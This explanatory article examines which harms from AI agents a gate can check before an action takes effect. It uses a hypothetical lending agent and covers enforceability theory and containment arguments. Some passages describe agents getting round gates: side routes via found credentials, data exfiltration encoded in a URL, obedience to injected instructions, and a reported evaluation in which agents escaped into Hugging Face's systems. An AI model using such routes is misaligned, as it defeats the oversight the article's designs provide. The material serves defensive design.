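# Which AI harms can be checked before an agent acts, and which cannot: biased decisions, manipulation, and goals pursued through innocent steps

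## Agents, actions and the check before an action takes effect

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions through software tools, such as querying databases, running code, sending messages or moving money. Organisations that let agents act on real systems often put a second program in between, which inspects each action just before it takes effect and allows it, changes it, stops it or passes it to a person. This check works well for some harms and poorly for others. The program can calculate whether a credit report is more than thirty days old, but it has no comparable calculation for whether a refusal of credit was biased, a letter manipulates its reader, or a harmless step belongs to a harmful plan.

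Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "agent". *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, defines it as an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions. For supervision, the tools are the part that matters. A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it produces a tool call, a structured request that names an operation, such as "send email", and fills in its inputs, such as an address, a subject and a body. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains to developers, the model never runs the operation itself. Other software runs it and returns the result to the model, which then continues.

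So a supervisor can check an action in the gap between the request and the event. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) calls this gap, between "the model decided to do this" and "this happened", the only place where enforcement is possible. That is a slight overstatement, because an operator can also withhold a tool or a password beforehand. Written instructions to the model are a weak substitute for these controls. In one result the paper cites, agents built on GPT-4, a 2023 model, about 24% of the time obeyed instructions that attackers had planted in text the agents read, and nearly twice as often under stronger attacks.

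The action boundary is the last point at which anyone can stop a proposed action before it has an effect outside the agent, and the gate is the program that checks actions at that point. Computer security has called this kind of program a "reference monitor" for half a century. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies Anderson's three criteria for a reference monitor to agents: the system invokes it on every access, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough to verify.

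### A lending agent

A hypothetical bank uses an agent to handle loan applications. The agent reads applicants' files, decides applications, writes to customers and pays out approved loans. Banks report somewhat similar uses of AI. In Reuters' *AI cuts some Deutsche Bank corporate loan decisions to minutes*, Deutsche Bank's technology chief claimed that AI had cut some decisions on smaller corporate loans from weeks to minutes, and that the bank had built an internal platform to monitor and control its agents. Arabian Business' *‘Agentic AI’ takes over credit sanctions role* describes a closer match. In it, an executive of the software firm Finastra describes an agent at Liv., a digital bank in the United Arab Emirates, that takes in credit-bureau scores and salary flows, approves or declines applications, books loans and sends the money, with no human involved. This is a vendor's account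 and may be overstated.

The lending agent scores borrowers, drafts text and takes actions, so it has the problems of all three kinds of system. The Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) attributes bias and drift to models that score borrowers, and invented facts to models that draft text. Agents also raise questions about authority, access control, stopping rules and logging.

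### One payment, from request to log entry

Suppose the agent has approved a loan of €20,000 and now proposes to pay it out. Its tool call names the payment system, the operation "transfer", the amount and the receiving account. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for gates of this kind, describes an action by six items: the tool, the operation, the parameters, the identity behind the request, the context built up during the session, and the time. The identity must cover the person the agent is working for, the service account it uses, the session, and the privileges that go with them.

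Next, the gate needs facts, which it should not take from the agent. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes one way to get them. The agent declares what it wants to do, and the gate returns a random identifier for that one action and a list of the required evidence. The agent then collects the evidence from independent sources. Each source checks a single condition and uses its own cryptographic key to sign its answer, the identifier and an expiry time. The agent carries the answers back to the gate but cannot forge them because it does not hold the keys. Such facts are attested fields, meaning that infrastructure or a third party writes them and the agent cannot. For the payout, the credit bureau might attest to the date of its report, and the bank's account system might attest that the receiving account belongs to the applicant.

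When the evidence arrives, the gate verifies each signature, confirms that each answer carries only this action's identifier, rejects anything expired, and checks that nothing is missing. It then applies the rule. Salfeld-Nebgen gives an example rule for a medical agent, which may prescribe a drug only if an interaction check has cleared it, the prescriber's licence is valid and the patient is at least eighteen, with further conditions for controlled substances. Each condition is a predicate, which is either true or false of the proposed action and its record. The gate refuses any action that the rule does not clearly permit.

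The gate can allow the payment, block it, alter it (for instance, by removing another customer's data from the payment reference) or escalate it to a loan officer. Errico adds deferral, for cases where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. *Kairos* (2026) notes that a monitor that can hold an effect back and release it later can enforce strictly more rules than one that can only let a run continue or cut it off. While the payment is held, however, the agent may keep working as though it had gone through, so the gate has to report a refusal back to the agent.

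The decision-maker can vary within a single gate. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes a design in which the language model proposes an action and a fixed, non-AI policy checker decides whether to allow it, so persuasive text cannot sway the decision. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules in its early stages and sends the actions they cannot settle to a judge, a model that estimates whether an action breaks a rule. On 300 test cases, the rule-based stages alone decided 280 correctly, and 99% of their decisions took less than half a millisecond. The team had written policies to cover those cases, so the test favored the rules. On a public set of 1,220 recorded agent steps, 502 (about 41%) reached the final judge.

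If the answer is yes, the gate carries out the transfer or gives the agent a permission for this transfer only. It then logs the identifier, the decision and the evidence. Each log entry also contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the entries before it, so later changes to the record can be detected. In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, a completed action also produces a signed receipt, which the rules for later actions can require. For example, the bank could refuse any payout without a receipt showing that the loan decision also went through the gate.

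### What information reaches the gate

The gate receives the type of action and its exact arguments, the identities, the attested fields and the history of what the agent has done so far. It needs the history because ordinary steps can combine to cause harm. Chen and colleagues describe an accounting agent that reads payroll data, a finance agent that puts the figures into a budget report, and a sales agent that mails the report to a customer. Each step is ordinary, but together they leak salaries. Their gate catches this by keeping its own record, outside the agents, of where values came from, and it ignores agents' unsupported claims about the source. Errico expresses a similar rule in a few lines, blocking any email to an outside address once the session has touched personal data. The record covers only instrumented paths, so a value that enters by any other path has no known source.

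The gate has no access to the agent's aims. Errico treats the model's reasoning as opaque, and notes that a gate on the network receives the user's original request only if someone passes it along. His partial remedy is "semantic distance", a numerical measure of how far an action has drifted from that request. The measure compares texts, so an agent with a bad aim would still score well if it chose its words well. Chen and colleagues' guarantee does not cover unobserved user intent, and Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that his design does not stop an agent that makes a properly evidenced request for the wrong reason.

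The gate also has no access to the recipient's mind, so it can check the full text of a letter but not the letter's effect on its reader. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge this limit to their own guarantee, noting that someone with permission to send email can still send harmful email.

Other people's cases are missing because the histories that Errico and Chen and colleagues describe each cover one session, and the session in which the agent refuses one applicant need not include the thousand others who applied that month. The bank could store the decisions on those applicants and supply them to the check, but the check would then assess a body of decisions rather than this one.

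The check cannot detect changes that happen after its evidence is issued. A source may attest at noon that a licence is valid, and the authority may revoke it at 12:05. An expiry time on the evidence shortens the period in which it can be out of date but does not eliminate it. Even before the evidence expires, as Salfeld-Nebgen stresses, a valid signature proves only that the source made the statement, not that it is true.

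### Why the check comes first

A check after an action has more information to use, including the consequences, but it comes too late for anything that nobody can undo. Errico separates reversible effects, such as deleting a record that the system keeps recoverable, from irreversible ones, such as a sent email or a financial transfer, and notes that some effects cascade into connected systems. A nightly review of the bank's log might well find the wrong payment, but it would not bring the money back. A gate such as *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts a program's requests to the operating system before the system executes them, so a denied operation never happens.

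Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its customers' traffic, and its own model labeled 0.8% of them (about 8,000) as irreversible. The model classified each call in isolation, with little information about the systems behind it, and nearly half the traffic was software engineering, so the share for a bank could be quite different. Some developers interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* (2026) limit irreversible actions by designing every agent action so that someone can undo it, or by requiring confirmation before a deletion.

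Instead of a program, a person can check each action. The Model Context Protocol (2024), a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a human should always be able to deny a tool call, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) keeps this recommendation. But asking a person every time does not scale well. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns of approval fatigue, in which users click "approve" by reflex, and advises sorting actions by reversibility and impact so that people review only those that fixed rules have neither allowed nor denied. Anthropic's figures for its coding agent partly support this concern. New users let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they had not simply stopped watching.

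### Only the routes that pass through

*Faramesh* (2026) states the principle that an action executes if and only if the gate authorises it. The "only if" part is harder to guarantee because it requires what security engineers call complete mediation. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as a requirement that every route that can produce a side effect must reach the shared gate first.

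Agents in real systems can act through many routes. Errico lists direct web requests, raw database connections, local files and shell commands as routes that a gate on the tool protocol does not cover. If the lending agent can run shell commands and finds a password for the payment system in a configuration file, it could reach that system without passing through the gate on the payment tool. Some tools also run outside the customer's machines. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes tools that the customer's application executes from tools, such as web search, that run on Anthropic's servers. A gate inside the bank's application cannot intervene between request and execution for tools that run on Anthropic's servers.

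One response is to move the check down to the operating system, as *AgentBouncer* does, where there are fewer ways to bypass it. But at that level, a letter to an applicant is just bytes going to a network address. Errico therefore holds that monitoring there cannot by itself support decisions that depend on context. *AgentBouncer* recovers some of that context by giving a language model the task and the tool call along with the low-level request, but this means the check again relies on fallible judgment.

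A permitted route can also give agents more access than its owner expected. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from an evaluation environment that denied them direct internet access. *Subjects, Not Authors* describes how they communicated with one another through a package mirror (a local store of software that they were allowed to use), then used unknown software flaws and exposed credentials to get further.

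### Four questions for the lending agent

Suppose the bank has closed the side routes and its gate works as designed. The agent is about to refuse an application, write to the applicant and run a database query.

An exact check is a fixed procedure that determines whether a condition is met from recorded facts, without interpretation. For example, to check whether a credit report is recent, the gate subtracts the report's date, which the bureau has attested to, from today's date and compares the result with the bank's limit of thirty days.

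The record of a single loan refusal may not show whether the decision was biased. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant with a modest income, two missed payments and a score just under its threshold. A fair lender might do the same, but a lender that waives the threshold for applicants from one part of town and applies it to those from another might also refuse this applicant and leave an identical record.

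Whether the letter is manipulative may depend on who reads it. It offers a smaller loan at a higher rate and includes the offer's real deadline, which is Friday. One reader will find the deadline useful to know, but another, frightened about the rent, will sign something she would have turned down with a week to think.

A harmless step may serve a forbidden end. Suppose a bank's agent is about to request a list of all customers who have missed a payment this quarter. It has permission to do so, and the bank uses such lists to send reminders. But the agent could also use the list to start steering customers in difficulty towards the most expensive product, a practice the bank forbids.

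Published lists of AI risks do not separate these kinds of questions. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), an MIT-based project and the largest such collection, groups 1,725 risks from 74 documents into seven domains. It lists leaks of personal data and security flaws, where a gate can often check a definite condition, alongside unfair discrimination, targeted manipulation and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Because it sorts risks by cause and type of harm, a bank using the list still has to work out which ones it could check with a timestamp.

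## What it means for a rule to be decidable before an action

Researchers who write about checking an agent's actions use "decidable" in at least three senses. It may mean that a fixed procedure can determine from recorded facts whether a rule is satisfied. It may mean that a gate can block every violation of the rule, whatever the agent does, without obstructing an agent that complies. Or it may mean, as in Alan Turing's work in the 1930s, that some algorithm answers a question correctly for every possible program.

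A rule can be decidable in one of these ways and not in another. Suppose the bank promises every applicant an answer within ten days. This promise can be checked exactly, because the log contains both dates, but a gate cannot enforce it. If the agent never proposes an answer, the gate has nothing to allow or block, so it cannot prevent a missed deadline. A gate could enforce a ban on emailing personal data to strangers, but only if it had correct answers to the question "does this text contain personal data?". *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses a similar ban as an example of a rule that depends on a question of meaning, which only a fallible judge can answer.

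Turing's sense of "decidable" differs from both. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program will ever send a message after reading a customer's file. But a gate can easily enforce a ban on doing so. It only needs to record whether the program has read a customer's file and, if it has, block every later message.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

A trace is the ordered record of an agent's actions, and a prefix is the part of a trace up to some moment. Theorists allow traces to be infinite because a system like the lending agent has no planned end. An ordinary rule divides all possible traces into those that comply and those that do not.

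Some violations happen at a definite step. If the bank forbids payments above €50,000 and the agent makes one, the trace up to and including that payment is a bad prefix, because nothing the agent does afterwards can make the trace comply. A safety property is a rule for which every violating trace has a bad prefix. Let S be the set of compliant traces. S is a safety property if every trace t outside S has a finite prefix m such that all traces beginning with m are also outside S. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) restates this definition from earlier work by Alpern and Schneider, with two tests for the "bad thing" that such a rule forbids: an observer can detect it in finite time, and no later event can remedy it. "Safety" is a technical term here and has little to do with danger, so a ban on sending email on Tuesdays is also a safety property.

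"Every application eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property rather than a safety property. However long an applicant has waited, the answer could still come tomorrow, so no finite record proves a violation. A rule is a liveness property if every finite record has some continuation that complies with it.

Schneider's 2000 paper *Enforceable Security Policies* examines which rules a monitor can enforce if it follows a program step by step and stops it when it is about to break the rule. Such a monitor observes only the current run, so the rule must judge each run by itself. The run may also end at any moment, so the monitor must reject any prefix that would be unacceptable if the run ended there, even if later steps could have made the run acceptable. Finally, it must reject a violating run after finitely many steps. Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, so such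 a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

Schneider illustrates the limit with a seller and a customer. "After the customer pays, the seller does nothing except deliver" is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by blocking every other action. But the seller can comply by doing nothing. The more useful rule, "payment guarantees delivery", is not a safety property.

A rule can also be a safety property and still be impossible to enforce. Schneider considers a rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A violation occurs at a definite moment, but the monitor cannot prevent it because it cannot stop time. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program, although this probably won't help the waiting user. The bank's ten-day promise also depends on real time, so the monitor cannot enforce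 it either.

When rules are safety properties, a bank can write and test them separately, because monitors that each enforce one rule will together enforce them all. Blocking more than necessary also never breaks a safety property, so a monitor can enforce a stricter rule than the intended one, though it will then block some acceptable actions, or in the extreme case every action.

### Ray's characterisation for gates

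Schneider's monitors end the whole run, whereas a gate for agents usually refuses one action and lets the agent carry on. Some of the actions it allows are irreversible. Ray's paper, from July 2026, works out what this kind of gate can enforce. In Ray's model, the gate receives the history of actions that have taken effect, the proposed action, and yes-or-no answers to a fixed list of predicates. It must then allow the action, block it or substitute another.

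Ray sets two requirements. The gate is sound if no sequence of proposals leads to a bad prefix among the actions that take effect. It is transparent if it never blocks or changes anything for an agent whose whole sequence of proposals complies. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, because a gate can be sound by blocking everything or transparent by allowing everything.

By Ray's Theorem 1, a gate can be both sound and transparent for a nonempty rule if and only if the rule is a safety property whose good prefixes the gate can recognise. A rule is nonempty if at least one trace complies with it. A good prefix is one that contains no bad prefix, so the agent can still comply from there. To recognise good prefixes, the gate needs enough memory and a procedure for using it. To enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, for example, it keeps a running total per recipient and day.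 Ray proves the theorem for gates whose memory consists of a fixed set of internal states, some stored values and counters. For gates in general, the condition is that some algorithm can tell good prefixes from bad ones using the same predicates.

One direction of the proof constructs a gate that tracks the current prefix and refuses exactly those actions that would make it bad. The gate is sound because a safety property can only be broken through a bad prefix. It is also transparent, since a compliant agent never proposes an action that would lead to one.

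Conversely, a gate can enforce only safety properties. Suppose a gate did enforce a rule that is not a safety property. Then some forbidden trace has no bad prefix, so after each step the agent could still change course and comply. Let an agent propose this trace one step at a time. At each step, the gate has the same history and proposal as it would with a second agent that will change course after that step and comply. Transparency requires the gate to allow the second agent's step, so it must allow the first agent's too. This holds at every step, so the whole forbidden trace takes effect. Ray shows that a gate that decides partly at random does no better.

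The theorem assumes that the answers to the predicates are correct, so the ban on emailing personal data counts as enforceable, given a perfect detector of personal data. With a fallible judge, the guarantee no longer holds, and there is a trade-off between missing violations and blocking permitted actions, which Ray analyses separately. The theorem also ignores the delays and retries that a refusal may cause. Soundness still holds, because it covers every sequence of proposals, but an agent behind a sound gate may get very little done.

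### "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation"

Ray's main counterexample is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. This is not a safety property because it has no bad prefix. However many steps pass after a payment without a confirmation, the confirmation could still come next.

When the agent proposes its first payment, an agent that will later obtain the confirmation has the same history as one that won't. If the gate blocks the payment, it obstructs an agent that would have paid and then obtained the confirmation, so it is not transparent. If it allows the payment, the agent may never obtain the confirmation, and the money has gone, so the gate is not sound. Substituting a different action would interfere with the compliant agent, and substituting an equivalent payment leads back to the same problem. Escalating the payment to a loan officer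 does not obviously help either, because the officer has no more information about the future than the gate has. Ray treats escalation as equivalent to substitution only if the person always returns an action that complies.

An older kind of monitor, the edit automaton, can enforce this rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives. *Kairos* attributes this extra power to monitors that can delay an effect. A bank can queue an irreversible payment before sending it, so Ray's claim that irreversibility removes this option seems too strong. Ray's gate cannot use a queue because the model requires an immediate decision on each proposal. A queue would help if the confirmation is a second employee's signature, but not if it is the recipient's acknowledgement of the money, which cannot arrive while the payment is held.

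Every real trace ends, so a rule that something must "eventually" happen can be given a deadline, but a deadline doesn't make the rule decidable before the action. If the bank closes its books at midnight and requires a confirmation by then, a missing confirmation becomes a violation at midnight, when the payment has already gone out and the gate can no longer block it.

In practice the bank would change the rule. "No payment without an earlier signature" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it. The same is true of "no second payment to an account while the first is unconfirmed", which limits the loss to one payment but does not guarantee any confirmation. Both differ from the original rule, and the bank has to decide whether the replacement protects it well enough.

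### Rules about several traces at once

Every rule so far applies to one trace at a time. Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for rules about a set of traces taken together. They model a system as the set of all traces it can produce. An ordinary rule is a set of acceptable traces, and a system complies if all its traces belong to that set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, so it is a set of sets of traces.

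One of their examples concerns a secret that a system stores in several shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. With two shares, the rule is that the system must never give out both across all its runs. In one trace, the agent sends out the first share and stops. In another, it sends out the second share and stops. A system that can produce only one of these traces complies, but a system that can produce both does not. No list of acceptable traces can express this rule, because each trace would have to be on the list, and a system that can produce both would then pass.

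This violation is still fairly easy to prove, since two finite traces are enough. Clarkson and Schneider call such a rule 2-safety, or k-safety for k traces, and prove that it is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. Their result is a method for verifying a system in advance. A gate at the bank could more simply keep one record across all sessions. The sessions then form a single long trace, and the gate blocks the second share because the first has already gone out. Whether a rule concerns one trace or many therefore depends partly on where the bank decides that a trace begins and ends.

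A longer log does not help when the rule concerns runs that never happened. Noninterference, a standard rule of confidentiality, requires that the commands of users with access to secrets make no difference to what other users observe. Checking whether a trace complies requires comparing it with the trace the system would have produced without those commands, which the log may not contain. Some definitions of fairness similarly compare how a lender treats, or would treat, different applicants.

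Rules about averages are also hard to decide before an action. Clarkson and Schneider consider a requirement that the mean response time over all runs stay below one second. A run with a slow response may be acceptable if the others are fast. Enough quick responses can bring any average back down, so there is no definite step at which a gate should intervene.

Blocking more is also not always the cautious choice when the rule is a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among the three unpredictably. It satisfies the rule that the possible outputs do not depend on the secret, because 0 and 1 are both possible whatever the secret is. If some of its behaviour is removed so that it always outputs the secret bit, the system breaks the rule, although it does nothing that the original could not do. A gate also removes behaviour,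 so it could in principle cause such a violation. The problem does not arise for the rule about secret shares, or for any other hyperproperty whose violations always show in finitely many finite traces.

Schneider notes that monitors described as preventing information leaks actually enforce a stricter safety property that rules out leaks. One such rule bans all messages after a secret file is read. This prevents leaks, but it also blocks every harmless message from then on.

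### The argument that harm is undecidable

Another argument concludes that no check for harm can work in every case. It starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Turing proved that no algorithm answers this correctly for all programs and inputs. Running the program and waiting cannot show that it will never stop, because a program still running after a year might stop a minute later.

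In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice generalized this result. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioral property that some programs have and others lack. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) applies the theorem to AI agents and spells out its conditions. The programs must come from a language that can express any computation, as Python and most other programming languages can. The property must concern what a program does, not how it is written. An algorithm can easily check whether a program's text contains the word "delete", but no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever delete anything.

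Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to harm. Their argument has seven steps:

1. No algorithm can tell, for every program T and input I, whether T stops when it runs on I.
2. Suppose there were an algorithm, Harm, that always finishes and correctly tells whether any given program will harm people when it runs on a given input.
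3. Some procedure, HarmHumans, harms people and takes a finite time to do so.
4. For any T and I, one can write a program that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then runs HarmHumans. This program harms people if and only if T stops.
5. Applying Harm to this program would reveal whether T stops. Since this would work for every T and I, it contradicts step 1, so Harm cannot exist.
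6. To contain a machine is to block its program if it would harm people and to allow it otherwise, which requires Harm.
7. A superintelligent machine, meaning one far more capable than the best human minds, could run any program on any input. Containing it is therefore as hard as deciding the question for all programs, and no algorithm can do it.

The first five steps are a standard proof with little to dispute. The conclusion about containment depends on the last two steps.

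### How far the argument reaches

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge objected to the seventh step. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but engineers need to understand particular programs. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends is quite predictable. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER also argues that engineers could build even a very capable AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs.

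Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They acknowledge that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works for restricted classes of programs, such as those used in train scheduling. But they think a machine built to help with epidemics or poverty could not be restricted in this way. CSER replies that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary either. CSER seems right, because a machine that can run any program will not necessarily run the ones that are hard to verify. However, CSER concedes that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

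The sixth step is also open to question, because it defines containment as blocking harmful programs and only those. A gate could be less precise. It could run only programs already proved harmless and block all the others, including many harmless ones that lack a proof. It could also stop every program after one minute, since running a program for a minute shows whether it finishes in that time. Alfonseca and colleagues accept approximate solutions but expect a small positive error rate even in the best case. That is true of errors overall, but a gate can be designed so that its only errors are blocking harmless programs. Their theorem does not show how much useful work such a gate would allow.

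A gate can also handle the program in the fourth step without much difficulty. It lets T run and blocks the call to HarmHumans if the program ever reaches it, so it doesn't need to find out whether T stops. This works because the proof treats HarmHumans as a single, explicit operation that a gate can look for. At a real bank no operation has that name, and the hard part is recognising which payments and letters are harmful. That is a problem of facts and interpretation, and it would remain even if Turing's theorem were false.

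The undecidability proof by Alfonseca and colleagues concerns whole programs, which a checker has to judge in advance. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, therefore goes too far in citing it for the claim that it is undecidable at runtime whether an action will cause harm. Großmann is more careful about newer results, noting that they describe the worst case and do not make every restricted system hard to verify. In one of them, Agarwal shows that deciding whether a neural network has a given alignment property on all possible inputs is undecidable for the most expressive networks. For simpler networks the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

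McCann concludes from Rice's theorem that the gate should examine the agent's structured requests, as the bank's gate does, instead of the program that produces them. Rice's theorem does not apply to checking whether a transfer request names an approved account, because that check concerns only a few fields of data.

In McCann's example, an agent has tools for email, database queries and web browsing, but a filter checks only the email. The agent reads sensitive customer records, encodes them in a web address and visits that address, which sends the data out. A gate that checks every request would check this one too, but it would still have to recognize the long string of characters in the address as customer data. McCann guarantees that the gate applies its policy to every request, but acknowledges that this does not make the policy good.

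Turing's limit applies directly when the request contains a program. Suppose the lending agent asks to run a script, and the bank forbids starting any script that would delete a customer record. Starting a script is a definite event that nobody can undo, so the rule is a safety property. But no algorithm can tell, for every script, whether it would delete a record, so the gate fails the second half of Ray's condition. The bank can refuse all scripts or accept only those written in a very limited language. It can also let a script run and check each operation when it comes up, as *AgentBouncer* does with requests to the operating system, so that it doesn't have to predict what the whole script will do.

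Predicting what an agent will do takes a lot of computation even when its options are limited. McCann estimates that the number of possible states grows as M^(NK) for N tools with M possible inputs over K steps. With five tools, ten inputs and four steps, there are 10^20 states. If the agent makes only one call per step, there are (NM)^K sequences, or about six million in the same example. A computer can check six million sequences, but each further step multiplies the number by fifty.

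### Four reasons why a rule has no exact check

When a bank cannot write an exact check for one of its rules, it is usually because a fact is missing, or because the rule requires judgement, depends on many traces, or depends on what happens later. Identifying the cause helps because the remedies differ, and some rules have several of these problems.

In the simplest case, a procedure for checking the rule exists, but the gate lacks a fact that the procedure needs. A bank can check a limit on an applicant's total debt by adding up the loans, but only if every lender reports them. The bank can often get the missing data by paying for another source or by making a field compulsory. Some facts are harder to obtain. Großmann notes that intentions can't be observed directly, and that people can reconstruct them after the event to fit almost any outcome. The agent's own aims are also missing facts,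 because the gate has no access to them.

Other rules need judgement even when the gate has the whole record. Ray's example is "Does this letter contain personal data?", and "Is this letter misleading?" is harder. Two careful employees reading the same letter may disagree, and more data about the letter might not settle the disagreement. The bank can substitute a narrower rule, such as a ban on letters that contain an account number. The gate can check this exactly, but it will miss a letter that identifies a customer by her street and her illness.

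When a rule depends on many traces, examining the action in front of the gate is not enough, even with that action's full history. This is true of the two shares of a secret when the gate's memory covers only one session. A longer memory solves that case, but not cases where the rule requires a comparison with a run that never took place or concerns an average that later runs can still change.

Finally, a rule may depend on what comes later, as with the payment that still lacks a confirmation or the script that might delete a record. This differs from a missing fact because there may be nobody who can supply the answer when the agent acts. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. As far as anyone knows at the time, the work is harmless. Then a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related binding, and the same work becomes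 useful for causing harm. A gate could not have detected this on the day of the request, whatever records it had, because the pathogen did not yet exist.

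## Freshness bounds, coverage ratios and approval tokens

Suppose the lending agent proposes to pay £12,400 to an applicant whose loan it has approved. The bank allows the payout only if the credit report is at most 24 hours old, the agent has read at least 95% of the required documents, and a loan officer has approved this exact payment. The 24-hour limit is stricter than the thirty days the bank allows for the credit decision, because money is about to leave. The gate finds this in the record:

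| Check | Recorded facts | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freshness | Report 26 hours old, bound of 24 hours | 26 ≤ 24 | Fails |
| Coverage | 19 of 20 required documents read, threshold 0.95 | 19/20 ≥ 0.95 | Passes |
| Approval | Token for £12,000, proposed payment of £12,400 | 12,400 = 12,000 | Fails |

The gate blocks the payment because the rule requires all three conditions. Any program with the same record would reach the same result. But each check is only a proxy for a harm that the gate cannot test for directly, so it can pass even when that harm occurs.

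### How old the information is

A freshness check tests whether t_now − t_obs ≤ B, where t_now is the current time, t_obs is the time at which someone observed the fact, and B is the freshness bound. The gate takes t_obs from a field that the credit bureau signs, and t_now from a clock that the agent cannot set. *The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects* (Schrock, 2026), an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, requires the organisation running the check to fix the clock, the maximum ages and the tolerated clock error in advance, so that whoever makes the request cannot loosen them. The gate should also reject reports dated in the future, because a negative age satisfies the formula.

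The harm here is that the bank acts on information that is no longer true. The check shows only that the observation is recent, and even that depends on which date the bureau signs. A report produced this morning may contain a balance that another lender sent three weeks ago. If the bureau signs only the production date, the old balance passes the check.

A recent observation can also be wrong by the time the agent uses it. If a fact changes at random moments, on average once every T hours, the chance that it changes within a hours of the observation is 1 − e^(−a/T). After 24 hours, this chance is about 1% for a fact that changes every hundred days on average, and about 63% for one that changes once a day on average. So it makes little sense to use the same freshness bound for every kind of fact.

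New debts tend to cluster in time. If someone takes out loans from five lenders on the same afternoon, each lender may see a fresh credit report that shows none of the other four loans.

### The gap between check and use

Even if the report is only one second old, some time passes between the check and the payment. Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, proves that if the check and the effect are separate steps, and something else can change the facts in between, a gate cannot guarantee that an action still meets its conditions when it takes effect. In the proof's counterexample, an agent asks to write to a file, and the gate checks that the file is unlocked and records permission. Another agent then locks the file. The write still goes ahead on the recorded permission, although the gate would now refuse it.

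A second check just before the write shortens the gap but does not close it, because the facts may still change between that check and the write. Escalation also leaves a gap, between when the loan officer looks at the facts and when her approval takes effect. To close the gap, the system has to make the check and the effect one indivisible step. A database transaction can do this by checking an account's balance and debiting it while preventing other transactions from changing it.

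The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, which allow outside events to happen at the worst possible moment. Fernandez accepts that the gap does no harm where nothing else can change the facts, and that if changes are random, the guarantee becomes a probability. The bank can put its own ledger and the payment into one transaction, but it cannot lock records held by the credit bureau while it pays. For facts that can change abruptly, Salfeld-Nebgen recommends a very short expiry time or querying the source again immediately before the action.

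### Approvals that later facts invalidate

An approval can go out of date within minutes if the case changes. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, describe an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves a $4,800 claim, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, so the claim now needs a senior employee's approval. The first approval was valid and is still recent, but it no longer covers the case.

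Their remedy is to record everything the approval relied on, including the facts, the policy version and the approver's authority. If a later log entry changes any of these, the permission to proceed lapses and the controller decides again. The lapse is permanent, even if the estimate goes back to $4,800. Just before the payment, the software that sends it confirms that the permission is still current. No new event may enter the log between this confirmation and the payment.

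In October 2026 the team reported a test of this design on 42 cases. Each case was a hand-written sequence of facts, documents, approvals and proposed actions, with no live agent. The team put specified failures into 27 cases and none into the other 15. They ran every case through their controller and through a simpler one that checks each proposal only once.

In 15 cases, a later event invalidated an approval. The simpler controller missed all 15, as its design guaranteed. The new controller detected all 15 and stopped 14 of the actions before they started. The remaining action was valid when it started, but the facts changed before its external effect was complete, so the system had to compensate for it afterwards. Both controllers caught another eight failures that were already present when the agent made its proposal.

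The extra checking also sent more work to people, raising escalations from 5 to 14 of the 43 proposed actions. In one clean case, the controller required a new decision because the amount had changed, although the new amount was within the same employee's authority. A cruder version cancelled a permission whenever anything in the case changed. On five further cases full of irrelevant events, it made 74 fresh decisions and cancelled five permissions unnecessarily, while the selective version did neither.

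These results show that the controller follows its specification, but they are weak evidence of how much it would help a real insurer, because the team wrote both the rules and the cases. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary gate that checks current policy at the moment of payment could detect many of the same changes, but they did not test one. Such a gate could catch the $7,200 case, for example, by comparing the amount with the $5,000 limit. Their method adds more when the new facts break no limit but would have mattered to the approver, such as an inspector's report of a new defect in a building. Even then, it works only if the report reaches the log in time and someone has listed inspections as something the approval depends on.

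### How much of the evidence the agent consulted

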